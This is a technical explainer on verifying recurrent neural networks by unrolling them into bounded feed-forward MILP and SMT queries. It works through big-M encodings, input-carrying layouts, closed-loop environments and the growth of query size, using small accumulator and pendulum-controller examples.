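# Unrolling recurrent neural networks into bounded feed-forward verification queries

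## Recurrent networks, verification queries and solvers

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words in a sentence or sensor readings, one element at a time, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Verifying a neural network means proving that every input in a given range leads to an acceptable output, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Exact solvers can produce such proofs, but they work on formulas of fixed size, and a network with a loop has no fixed size. Unrolling removes the loop by copying the network once for each of a chosen number of steps and connecting the copies in a row. The unrolled network computes the same outputs as the original for sequences of that length, and a solver can check it, but it grows with every added step.

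### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and passes each entry through an activation function. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum, bias included, that enters its activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Bollig (2026) defines the function of the whole network in *Verification of Neural Networks* as the composition of its layers, with the output of each layer serving as the input of the next. The network keeps no state between inputs, so one input does not affect how it processes the next.

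A recurrent network adds a memory, the hidden state. In Bollig's definition the network has an initial hidden state h_0, a layer that updates the state and a layer that produces outputs. At time step t the update takes the current input x_t and the previous state h_{t-1} and computes

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here W_h holds the weights on the old state, W_x the weights on the new input, and b the biases. The output layer computes the output y_t from h_t. The cell is the part that the network applies once per time step, with the same weights each time. Other cells, such as the LSTM, have more complex updates.

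*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. The cell has one neuron, both weights are 1, and the bias and initial state are 0. The update is h_t = max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t), and the output equals the state. The steps for the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 are as follows.

| Step t | Input x_t | Previous state | Pre-activation | New state h_t |
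|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

At step 3 the input is negative, but the output is still positive because the state carries over the earlier inputs. At step 4 the sum falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero, so nothing from the earlier steps carries forward.

### Verification queries

Jacoby and colleagues write a verification query for a feed-forward network as a condition P on the input, the network N and a condition Q on the output. The solver searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. Q is the negation of the property the engineer wants to prove, because the search is for a violation. Suppose the property is that every input of at most 5 gives an output below 20. The solver then searches for an input of at most 5 with an output of 20 or more. If no such input exists,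 the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property is proved. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the solver returns the input as a counterexample. In Jacoby and colleagues' small example network, the input −10 gives exactly 20, so the property is false.

VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, can only be used to check whether a satisfying input exists. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the specification's writer must therefore negate a "for all inputs" property by hand. Forgetting to do so is a serious error because a SAT answer to the un-negated query shows only that some input satisfies the property.

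A query about a recurrent network needs a fourth part, the horizon T, which is the number of time steps it covers. P now constrains the whole sequence x_1 to x_T, and Q can refer to the output at any step. For the one-neuron network, Jacoby and colleagues let every input lie between −3 and 3, set T = 5 and ask whether the output can reach 16 at some step. Each step adds at most 3, so the output never exceeds 15 and the query is UNSAT. If the threshold were 15, the query would be SAT, with five inputs of 3 as the counterexample. The proof for 16 holds only for five steps, since six inputs of 3 bring the output to 18.

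A bound on the output is a simple safety property. Safety properties require that a system never enters a bad state; Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a robot that must not exceed a speed limit near human workers. Robustness properties require that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, state one for networks that classify sequences, such as the pen strokes of a handwritten digit. If the network classifies a sequence correctly, it must still assign the same class when the input at each time step moves by a distance of up to ε. In the matching query, P requires every x_t to lie within ε of its original value, and Q holds when some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. With ten digits, Q is an "or"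 over the nine other classes. Each additional time step adds its own perturbation, so a longer sequence also enlarges the search space.

### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A sound method can be incomplete, because it may answer "unknown".

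*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) compares bound propagation with an exact encoding on a tiny recurrent network with two inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output is at most 2 at a given step. Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain its value. The output's range is 0 to 1 after one step, 0 to 2 after two and 0 to 3 after three, so the method can no longer prove the property at step 3, even though the true output is 0 at every step. Two neurons feed the output, one raising it and the other lowering it, and both depend on the same inputs in such a way that the increase never exceeds the decrease. Bound propagation loses this dependence because it treats each range separately. The exact encoding keeps it, which is enough to prove the property.

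Bounds can also be part of a complete method. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, is sound because it computes ranges that contain every possible output and perhaps other values. In the competition report *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), its developers describe it as also complete for ReLU networks. It can split a hard problem into smaller ones and try again.

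*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes SobolBox, a tool that estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs. Its developer describes its UNSAT answers as high-confidence but unsound, because a violation may lie between the samples. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

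A sound solver's guarantees hold only for a mathematical model of the network. Many solvers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every operation. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires query writers to permit real-number reasoning explicitly, by giving the variables the type "real". The difference can matter more for recurrent networks, because a rounding error in the hidden state passes on to the next step. SAT answers are easier to trust, since anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it.

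### How solvers treat a ReLU

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and output y has two linear cases, y = 0 when z ≤ 0 and y = z when z > 0. Fixing the case for every neuron makes the whole network linear. If P and Q are also conjunctions of linear inequalities, the query becomes a linear programme, which is solvable in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right combination of cases, which MILP and SMT solvers search for in different ways.

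A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means y = z and 0 means y = 0. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so that δ may be 0.4, and solves the resulting linear programme. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the query is UNSAT. If it has a solution in which every δ is 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional δ, creates one subproblem with δ = 0 and another with δ = 1, and treats each in the same way. This procedure, called branch and bound, saves work when a looser problem is found early to have no solution, because the solver can then skip every combination of the remaining δ values in that subproblem.

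A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver works on a logical formula. Bollig writes the ReLU as "(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)". One component of the solver chooses a side of each "or", and another checks whether the chosen linear constraints can all hold together. If they cannot, and the conflict comes from only two choices, for example neuron 1 being positive and neuron 7 being zero, the solver records that pair as forbidden and tries different choices. The new rule excludes every combination that contains the pair. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in VNN-COMP 2026, combines this learning from conflicts with bounds on the neurons.

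Both searches may have to consider two cases for each neuron, which gives up to 2^k combinations for k neurons. Stable neurons, whose sign is known in advance, do not add to this number. If bound propagation shows that z is never negative, the solver can replace the ReLU with y = z; if z is never positive, it can use y = 0. Lin and Hong note that both replacements are exact. A neuron is unstable if its computed lower bound is below zero and its upper bound is above zero. In the network of Hosseini and colleagues, one neuron computes the ReLU of the sum of two inputs between 0 and 1. The sum cannot be negative, so the neuron is stable and the solver can replace the ReLU with the sum itself.

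Stability depends on the allowed inputs as well as on the weights. For the one-neuron network with five steps and inputs between −3 and 3, bound propagation gives a pre-activation between −3 and 3 at step 1, between −3 and 6 at step 2, and between −3 and 15 at step 5. The neuron is unstable at all five steps, so there are up to 32 combinations. If the inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, every pre-activation is positive, the network adds up its inputs, and a single linear programme gives the largest possible output. Loose bounds can also cause a neuron to be treated as unstable when its true value never changes sign, and the solver may then spend time on a case that cannot occur.

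### Why the loop has to go

A MILP or SMT problem contains a finite list of variables, each with one value, but a neuron in a recurrent network can have a different value at each step. Using a single variable h for the one-neuron network would give the constraint h = max(0, h + x). This constraint describes a state that stays the same from one step to the next, which happens only if x = 0, or if h = 0 and x is not positive. None of the four steps in the table satisfies it. The solver would therefore check only unchanging states and miss the rest of the network's behavior.

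Each time step therefore needs its own variables, and the number of steps has to be fixed before the solver starts. Albarghouthi describes a recurrent network as an infinite family of loop-free graphs, one for each sequence length. Choosing a horizon selects one of these graphs. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with a ReLU cell and a sigmoid output (which maps a number into the range 0 to 1), whether some input sequence, of whatever length, brings the output to at least one half. For networks that control agents in an environment, Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable over a fixed number of steps but undecidable when the number of steps is unbounded.

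Query formats have only recently begun to support multiple copies of a network. VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed a single network, so users who needed several copies had to merge them into one file. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several copies and mark them as equal, so a solver can apply what it deduces about one copy to another. Several tools in VNN-COMP 2026, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, list recurrent networks as a supported architecture. But the competition report's overview of benchmark network types doesn't include any recurrent networks, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well the tools handle them.

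Unrolling comes from machine learning practice. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, works backwards through a computation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and it needs a graph without loops. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes unrolling as common in this step of training. Training works on particular sequences, so each pre-activation has a single value that determines which case its ReLU is in. A verification query covers a range of sequences, so the same ReLU can fall into either case.

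## Building one query from copies of a ReLU cell

An unrolled query contains one block of constraints for each time step. Every block describes the same cell with the same weights but has its own variables, and the hidden state output by one block is an input to the next.

### The block for one time step

For step t the query declares variables for the input x_t, the state p_t that enters the cell, the pre-activation z_t, the new hidden state h_t and the output y_t. The initial state h_0 is a constant. Four constraints connect them:

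```
p_t = h_{t-1}
z_t = W_h p_t + W_x x_t + b
h_t = ReLU(z_t)
y_t = W_y h_t + c
```

The first line joins the block to the one before it. An encoder can also leave out p_t and write h_{t-1} directly in the second line, which gives the same solutions with fewer variables. The weights W_h, W_x and W_y and the biases b and c are numbers, identical in all T blocks. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues name this repetition and depth as the two structural differences from ordinary feed-forward networks that matter for verification. A general-purpose MILP solver receives only the numbers, with nothing to mark the blocks as copies of one another.

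The ReLU line is not linear. Hosseini and colleagues write it as h_t ≥ z_t, h_t ≥ 0 and h_t = δ_t z_t with δ_t either 0 or 1, but the last equation multiplies two variables, which a linear solver cannot accept. The big-M encoding replaces that equation with two inequalities. It needs a lower bound l_t and an upper bound u_t on the pre-activation, with l_t ≤ 0 ≤ u_t, and gives each neuron four constraints:

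```
h_t ≥ z_t
h_t ≥ 0
h_t ≤ z_t - l_t (1 - δ_t)
h_t ≤ u_t δ_t
```

If δ_t = 1, the third line becomes h_t ≤ z_t, and combining it with the first gives h_t = z_t. If δ_t = 0, the fourth line becomes h_t ≤ 0, and combining it with the second gives h_t = 0. In each case, the other upper limit on h_t has no effect because the bounds already guarantee it.

The name comes from versions that use one large constant M. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), M. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues unrolled recurrent networks and passed the result to the MILP solver Gurobi. Their slides for a talk on that work show the four inequalities with M in place of both −l_t and u_t, and with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped.

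The method is unsound if the constant M is too small. For the accumulator of Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with inputs between −3 and 3, an encoding with M = 10 caps every state at 10. When asked whether the output can reach 12 within five steps, the solver returns UNSAT, although four inputs of 3 bring the output to 12.

A constant that is too large keeps the encoding correct but weakens the relaxations that branch and bound relies on. Suppose the pre-activation at step 1 is 0, so the true state is 0. If δ_1 can be fractional, the bounds −3 and 3 allow a state of up to 1.5, while M = 100 allows up to 50. Bounds that differ by step avoid both problems. For the accumulator, the lower bound is −3 at every step and the upper bound at step t is 3t.

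### Why the encoding is exact

For any fixed input sequence x_1 to x_T, the constraints allow exactly one value for each hidden state, the one the recurrent network computes. The proof is by induction on the time step. At t = 0, the query and the network both have the constant state h_0. If h_{t-1} in the query equals the network's state after t−1 steps, the linear equation fixes z_t at the network's pre-activation, and the big-M block allows only h_t = max(0, z_t), which is the network's next state. When z_t = 0, δ_t can take either value, but h_t is 0 in both cases. The states therefore agree at every step up to T, and so do the outputs.

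The constraints never exclude a real run of the network, provided that every pre-activation an allowed sequence can produce at step t lies between l_t and u_t. The proof uses the bounds nowhere else, so an error in computing them is enough to invalidate it.

With valid bounds, the query has a solution exactly when some allowed sequence of length T violates the property. Bollig proves the corresponding equivalence for feed-forward networks by induction on the number of layers. In the proof, the formulas for the first layers and the next layer share variables for the values passed between them. Unrolling is the special case in which every new layer's formula uses the same weights. The equivalence also covers sequences shorter than T, since h_t depends only on the first t inputs, but it does not extend to step T + 1.

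### The accumulator over five steps and six

Jacoby and colleagues ask whether the accumulator's output can reach 16 within the first five steps. The output equals the state, so the query doesn't need the variables y_t. The five copies are as follows.

| Step t | Pre-activation | Upper limits on the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z_1 = x_1 | h_1 ≤ z_1 + 3(1 − δ_1), h_1 ≤ 3δ_1 |
| 2 | z_2 = h_1 + x_2 | h_2 ≤ z_2 + 3(1 − δ_2), h_2 ≤ 6δ_2 |
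| 3 | z_3 = h_2 + x_3 | h_3 ≤ z_3 + 3(1 − δ_3), h_3 ≤ 9δ_3 |
| 4 | z_4 = h_3 + x_4 | h_4 ≤ z_4 + 3(1 − δ_4), h_4 ≤ 12δ_4 |
| 5 | z_5 = h_4 + x_5 | h_5 ≤ z_5 + 3(1 − δ_5), h_5 ≤ 15δ_5 |

Each step also has the constraints −3 ≤ x_t ≤ 3, h_t ≥ z_t and h_t ≥ 0, with δ_t equal to 0 or 1. The property is violated if any of h_1 to h_5 is 16 or more.

No δ_t exceeds 1, so the last column gives h_t ≤ 3t ≤ 15, and the query is UNSAT. The bound holds even for fractional δ_t, so for any single step the first linear programme rules out a state of 16, and the solver need not try the 32 combinations of cases.

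Most of the work has gone into the bounds, which Jacoby and colleagues derive from the sum of the positive inputs so far.

A sixth step adds one more row:

```
z_6 = h_5 + x_6
h_6 ≤ z_6 + 3(1 - δ_6)
h_6 ≤ 18 δ_6
```

Adding the option h_6 ≥ 16 to the violation condition makes the query SAT. The input sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 produces the states 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, with every δ_t equal to 1. The solver may return another sequence, such as 1 followed by five 3s, which ends at exactly 16. A state of at least 16 at step 6 requires at least 13 at step 5, 10 at step 4, 7 at step 3, 4 at step 2 and 1 at step 1, so the neuron must be positive at every step, and only one of the 64 combinations of cases contains counterexamples.

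### Violations at some step

The condition "h_1 ≥ 16 or … or h_5 ≥ 16" is not a linear constraint, so a MILP needs extra variables for it. The encoder adds a binary variable q_t for each step and requires

```
h_t ≥ 16 q_t   for t = 1 to 5
q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5 ≥ 1
```

If q_t = 1, the output must reach 16 at step t. If q_t = 0, the inequality only requires the state to be at least 0, which always holds. For an output that can be negative, the encoder uses a known lower bound, as in the big-M block.

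The alternative is to run five queries, one for each step. The combined query is SAT if any of the five is SAT, and UNSAT if all five are UNSAT. The query for step t needs only the first t copies, because later inputs cannot change an earlier output. The separate queries repeat the early copies, but each has a simpler violation condition.

The simpler condition helps for the accumulator. In the combined query, the solver's first linear programme allows fractional q_t, and the inputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 satisfy it with q_4 = 1/16 and q_5 = 15/16. The solver must then branch on the q_t, unless preprocessing establishes that q_5 cannot exceed 15/16 and must therefore be 0. The separate queries need no branching because the first linear programme of each is infeasible.

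A MILP solver can also maximise the output at a given step instead of testing a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues describe their check as finding the largest value and then comparing it with the limit. The maximum at step 5 of the accumulator is 15, so this one result is enough to check any threshold at that step.

Splitting the query into a separate check for each step works only when the violation is an "or" of conditions on individual steps. The property "the output stays below 16 at every step" can be split because one bad step violates it. The property "the output is 0 at some step" is violated only if the output is above 0 at every step, so one query must include all those conditions together. For example, suppose the accumulator runs for two steps and P requires x_1 + x_2 = 0. If x_1 is zero or negative, the output is 0 at step 1. If x_1 is positive, the second input cancels it and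 the output is 0 at step 2. The property therefore holds for every allowed sequence, but separate checks would fail at both steps, because the inputs 1 and −1 give a nonzero output at step 1, and −1 and 1 give one at step 2.

Such conditions arise in Zhang and colleagues' network. Neuroscientists use recurrent networks to model decision-making, and this one learned a task in which people or animals watch moving dots and report whether they drift left or right. The network counts as choosing one direction only if each of its last r outputs is at least 0.5. One property requires the network to choose that direction whenever every stimulus input exceeds a threshold. It is violated if any of the last r outputs is below 0.5 for such inputs, so the violation is an "or" over those steps. In another version of the property, P limits only the average of the stimulus inputs. An unrolled query can express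 this limit as a single linear constraint across many time steps because all the inputs are variables in the same problem.

The network runs for 110 steps, but its inputs are constant during the first 10. Zhang and colleagues note that those steps can be computed in advance, so the query can start from the state after step 10, which is a known vector.

### The same query for an SMT solver

An SMT solver accepts "or" directly, so the five-step query needs neither binary variables nor bounds. Using Bollig's formula for a ReLU, it reads:

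```
h_0 = 0

for each t from 1 to 5:
    -3 ≤ x_t  and  x_t ≤ 3
    z_t = h_{t-1} + x_t
    (z_t ≤ 0 and h_t = 0)  or  (z_t > 0 and h_t = z_t)

h_1 ≥ 16  or  h_2 ≥ 16  or  h_3 ≥ 16  or  h_4 ≥ 16  or  h_5 ≥ 16
```

The "for each" line is shorthand, since the solver receives five written-out copies with separate variable names.

Suppose the solver tries the option h_5 ≥ 16. This rules out the case h_5 = 0, so z_5 must be at least 16. Since x_5 is at most 3, h_4 must be at least 13. The same reasoning gives h_3 ≥ 10, h_2 ≥ 7 and h_1 ≥ 4. But h_1 can be at most x_1, which is at most 3, so this option fails, and the options for earlier steps fail sooner.

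Leaving out the bounds removes one source of error, because no constant can be too small, but it also removes information the solver could use. In the MILP, h_5 ≤ 15 was part of the problem, whereas here the solver has to derive the contradiction through all five copies. An encoder can add the bounds to the formula as extra constraints.

### Input on Start and Input on Demand

In the constraints so far, x_3 enters at the third copy. Many tools for feed-forward networks require all inputs to enter at the first layer and each layer to connect only to the next. To use such a tool, the encoder has to carry x_3 through the layers for steps 1 and 2 to the third copy. Akintunde and colleagues define two layouts that do this.

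In Input on Start, the first layer multiplies every input by W_x. The later layers carry the products W_x x_t and add each one to the state at its step. In Input on Demand, the layers carry the original inputs and multiply each one by W_x only at its own step. In the weight matrices below for T = 3, semicolons separate rows of blocks, I is an identity matrix, and 0 is a block of zeros.

| Layer | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
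|---|---|---|
| 1 | [W_x, 0, 0; 0, W_x, 0; 0, 0, W_x] | [W_x, 0, 0; 0, I, 0; 0, 0, I] |
| 2 | [W_h, I, 0; 0, 0, I] | [W_h, W_x, 0; 0, 0, I] |
| 3 | [W_h, I] | [W_h, W_x] |
| 4 | W_y | W_y |

Layer 2 of Input on Start receives h_1, W_x x_2 and W_x x_3. Its upper row computes W_h h_1 + W_x x_2, the pre-activation for step 2, and its lower row passes on W_x x_3. Layer 2 of Input on Demand receives h_1, x_2 and x_3. Its upper row applies W_x to x_2 to compute the same pre-activation, and its lower row passes on x_3.

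For a horizon of T steps, the first weight matrix of Input on Start has T copies of W_x along its diagonal, which the paper writes as a Kronecker product of an identity matrix with W_x. Each later layer carries one fewer input. The paper prints the matrices transposed, and its identity blocks in the hidden layers are one time step too small for the dimensions to match, so the table uses the sizes that fit. The paper's cell has no bias, but one can be added by placing b in each layer's bias vector at the positions that compute the state.

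Akintunde and colleagues prove an equivalence theorem for each layout, showing that the feed-forward network gives the same output as the recurrent network for every input sequence of length T. The proof is again by induction over time steps. The state part of layer k equals the hidden state h_k, and the last layer applies W_y to h_T.

For each remaining step, Input on Start carries one number per hidden unit, while Input on Demand carries one per input. The network in the paper's experiments has 16 hidden units and reads two numbers per step, so Input on Demand gives the smaller problem. Input on Start would carry less if the cell had more inputs than hidden units.

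### Carrying negative values

The layer still applies its activation function after multiplying by these matrices, so the identity blocks alone cannot guarantee that a value passes through unchanged. A ReLU would turn a carried value of −1 into 0. For example, with inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the accumulator's correct states are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If a ReLU clips the carried inputs, the last two inputs become 0 and the states are 0.5, 2, 2 and 2. A solver given the clipped network would wrongly report that the state can never fall.

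Akintunde and colleagues say the carried values are "passed unchanged", which their theorems require. However, their definition of a feed-forward network allows only ReLU activations in hidden layers, and they never mention identity nodes. Read literally, the construction is correct for Input on Demand only if no carried input is negative. That condition is not enough for Input on Start, because a negative weight can make W_x x_t negative even when x_t is positive. This matters in their own experiment, where the network observes a pendulum's angle, which is negative when the pendulum leans left.

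The theorems hold once the carried positions use the identity function. The paper does not say how its tool, RNSVerify, treats these positions, but readers can check the source code, which Imperial College London offers for download.

Some tools accept only ReLU layers. One way to carry a signed value x through these layers is to split it into two non-negative parts, using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Bollig's example network for the maximum of two numbers carries one of its inputs past a ReLU layer this way. The first ReLU layer makes the split, later ones leave both parts unchanged, and the copy of the cell that uses x subtracts the second part from the first.

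If the input has a known lower bound, the encoder can shift the value instead. For the accumulator, it would carry x_t + 3, which is never negative, and subtract 3 at step t. The ReLUs on the carried values are then stable, so they add no cases to the search.

### The recursive encoding

Carrying inputs is a cost of the layered format. A MILP has no layers, and a constraint for step 3 can mention x_3 directly. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, encode the recurrent network in the MILP without first turning it into a layered one. They define the set of reachable hidden states at each step from the set at the step before:

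```
I_t = { ReLU(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b) :  x_t allowed at step t,  h_{t-1} in I_{t-1} }
```

I_0 contains the initial state. For the accumulator, I_1 is the range from 0 to 3, I_2 from 0 to 6, and I_5 from 0 to 15. The MILP represents these sets exactly, using real and binary variables. Each step's hidden state is named once, and the next step's constraints refer to it by that name.

For a single run of the network over T inputs, the result is the list of blocks from the beginning of this section, so it still contains one copy of the cell per step. Hosseini and Lomuscio use "unrolling" only for the layered construction of Akintunde and colleagues, and report that their own encoding uses fewer variables.

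The encoding also handles stacked recurrent layers, whereas Akintunde and colleagues define their layouts for a single layer. The query for a stack has one block for each layer at each time step. The block for layer i at step t takes as input the output of layer i−1 at the same step and layer i's own state from step t−1.

### Adding an environment

In the queries so far, the solver could choose every input freely within its range. When a network controls something, its outputs influence what it observes next. Akintunde and colleagues model this closed loop with an environment that has a state s_t, an observation function that determines what the network receives, and a transition function that computes the next state from the current state and the network's action. Both functions must consist of linear pieces, so that a MILP can express them. One time step of the loop has these constraints:

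```
x_t = observe(s_t)
h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)
a_t = W_y h_t + c
s_{t+1} = transition(s_t, a_t)
```

P now restricts only the environment's initial state, and Q describes a bad environment state. With a deterministic environment, the initial state fixes everything that follows.

A small example shows how much this can change an answer. The accumulator observes the environment's state s_t and uses its own hidden state h_t as the action. Each action reduces the environment's state by half the action's value, so s_{t+1} = s_t − h_t/2. Starting from s_1 = 3, the loop runs as follows.

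| Step t | Environment state s_t | Hidden state h_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | −2.625 | 1.125 |
| 5 | −3.1875 | 0 |

A smaller positive start scales all these numbers down in proportion, and a start of zero or below keeps the hidden state at 0. For starts between −3 and 3, the output therefore never exceeds 4.5 in five steps, so a query for an output of at least 5 is UNSAT. With free inputs, the same query is SAT because two inputs of 3 bring the output to 6.

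Akintunde and colleagues used a simulated pendulum as the environment, and the controller network had to keep it upright. At each step the controller reads the angle and angular velocity, computes a score for each of two forces, −1 and 1, and applies the force with the higher score. The pendulum's motion is nonlinear, so they trained a ReLU feed-forward network to approximate it. Each time step of the query therefore contains a copy of the controller's cell and a copy of the environment network.

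The pendulum's initial angle lies between 0 and π/64 and its initial velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property is that after n steps the pendulum leans no further left than a limit ε. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, RNSVerify returned a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network applies the force −1 at every step, and the angle ends at −0.046, just past the limit of about −0.045.

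Proofs and counterexamples of this kind apply to the approximated pendulum. A counterexample is easy to check by running the original simulator from the same starting state. A proof holds for the original simulator only if the constraints also allow for the approximation error, which matters when margins are as thin as the one in this counterexample.

RNSVerify also checks properties of the form "C2 holds within k steps, and C1 holds until then", for example, that a vehicle stays on its track until it reaches its destination. The procedure adds the constraints for one step at a time to the query and keeps only the paths on which C2 has not yet held. If no paths remain, the property holds. If a remaining path violates C1, the property is false, and that path is a counterexample. Otherwise, the procedure continues to the next step. If any path remains after k steps, the property is false.

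Naming each hidden state once saves the most in the closed loop. Akintunde and colleagues define each action as a function of all the observations so far, so their procedure adds a new unrolled network at every time step, with one copy of the cell for the first action, two for the second and three for the third. The second and third networks both compute h_1 again. Three actions take six copies of the cell, whereas the recursive encoding takes three, because the block for step 3 reuses the existing variable h_2.

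Hosseini and colleagues give a short recursive procedure for building the constraints. For step t, it first builds the constraints for step t−1, then declares one new environment state and one new hidden state, and adds a single constraint linking this pair to the previous pair. The result has the same form as the path formula in bounded model checking.

The encoding is exact only if it keeps the pair together. In the example above, s_1 lies between −3 and 3 and h_1 between 0 and 3. If the encoding treated these ranges as independent, s_2 = s_1 − h_1/2 could be anything from −4.5 to 3. But h_1 is positive only when s_1 is, and the true range of s_2 is −3 to 1.5.

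An environment can also be non-deterministic, meaning that several next states are possible after the same action. Hosseini and Lomuscio allow this by letting the transition return a set of states. In the query, inequalities then replace the transition equation. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the example environment, the constraint becomes

```
s_t - h_t/2 - 0.1  ≤  s_{t+1}  ≤  s_t - h_t/2 + 0.1
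```

and the solver can choose a new disturbance at every step. The same device can absorb a known bound on the error of an approximated environment. Hosseini and colleagues extend the loop to several agents, each with its own observations and hidden state. Every time step then contains one copy of each agent's cell, and a single transition constraint combines all their actions.

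## Size and worst-case difficulty of the unrolled query

If an encoding defines each hidden state only once, the size of the unrolled query grows linearly with the number of time steps. The number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs grows exponentially, and no known algorithm solves all such queries in less than exponential time.

### Variables and constraints

The requirements below are for one time step of a cell with m inputs, h hidden units and o outputs. The encoding uses one big-M block per time step and omits the optional copy p_t of the incoming state.

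| Part of the block | Real variables | Binary variables | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x_t, with a range for each entry | m | 0 | 0 | 2m |
| Pre-activation z_t | h | 0 | h | 0 |
| Hidden state h_t | h | h | 0 | 4h |
| Output y_t | o | 0 | o | 0 |

Over T steps, the query has T(m + 3h + o) variables, T(h + o) equations and T(2m + 4h) inequalities. At most hT of the variables are binary, since a stable neuron does not need one. If the violation may occur at any step, the variables q_t add at most T more binaries, along with T + 1 inequalities, so the size of the query still grows linearly in T.

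The pendulum controller of Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues has two inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs. One step takes 52 variables (16 binary), 18 equations and 68 inequalities. Eight steps take 416 variables (128 binary), and a hundred steps take 5,200 (1,600 binary). The effect of cell size is not fully reflected in these totals, because each pre-activation depends on the whole previous state. The matrix W_h contributes 256 coefficients per step here and would contribute 1,024 with 32 hidden units.

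The constants in the constraints can also grow. Suppose the accumulator doubled its old state at each step, so that h_t = ReLU(2h_{t-1} + x_t), with inputs between −3 and 3. The upper bounds on the pre-activation would be 3, 9, 21 and 45 for the first four steps, and 3(2^t − 1) in general. The number of digits in a bound grows in proportion to t, so the query is still polynomially long, but a floating-point solver must handle constants of very different sizes.

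Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of variables grows at most linearly with the number of steps for a closed loop with any number of agents. They separately count free variables (such as inputs), variables that the constraints define in terms of others, and discrete variables. The constraints for the states reachable after t steps need at most t + 1 times as many variables of each kind as one application of the system's update.

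### Cubic growth in the published sizes

The MILPs that Akintunde and colleagues gave to Gurobi grew much faster than the number of time steps. For one step of the pendulum system, including the network that approximates the environment, the MILP had 273 variables. For eight steps, it had 11,130 with the Input on Start layout and 4,970 with Input on Demand, compared with the 2,184 that proportional growth would give.

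The paper lists these sizes without a growth formula, but the differences between successive entries are enough to derive one. A sequence that follows a cubic polynomial has constant third differences. The calculation below uses the published variable counts for Input on Demand.

| Steps | Variables | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | | | |
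| 2 | 620 | 347 | | |
| 3 | 1,055 | 435 | 88 | |
| 4 | 1,590 | 535 | 100 | 12 |
| 5 | 2,237 | 647 | 112 | 12 |
| 6 | 3,008 | 771 | 124 | 12 |
| 7 | 3,915 | 907 | 136 | 12 |
| 8 | 4,970 | 1,055 | 148 | 12 |

The polynomial 2n³ + 32n² + 237n + 2 reproduces all eight variable counts for Input on Demand. For Input on Start, the third difference is 64 throughout. If these patterns continued to 20 steps, Input on Demand would need 33,542 variables and Input on Start 114,862, compared with 5,460 if the one-step size grew linearly.

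The constraint counts are also cubic, with third differences of 15 and 80, if one entry is a misprint. For Input on Start at two steps, the cubic pattern gives 911 constraints, but the table lists 736, which is also the number in the neighbouring column for variables.

The cubic growth comes from combining the closed-loop algorithm with the layered format. At step k the algorithm adds a new unrolling of length k, and layer l of that unrolling carries the k − l inputs that later layers still need. An unrolling of length k therefore carries k(k − 1)/2 input vectors in total, and the unrollings for n steps carry (n³ − n)/6, which is 84 for eight steps. A query without an environment needs only one unrolling, so its layered version grows quadratically and carries 28 vectors for eight steps.

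In Input on Start, each carried vector holds 16 numbers, one for each hidden unit. The third differences, 64 and 12, are in the ratio 16 to 3, as are 80 and 15. This suggests that Input on Demand carried three numbers per step. The paper describes only two inputs, so the tool probably differed from the description in some way.

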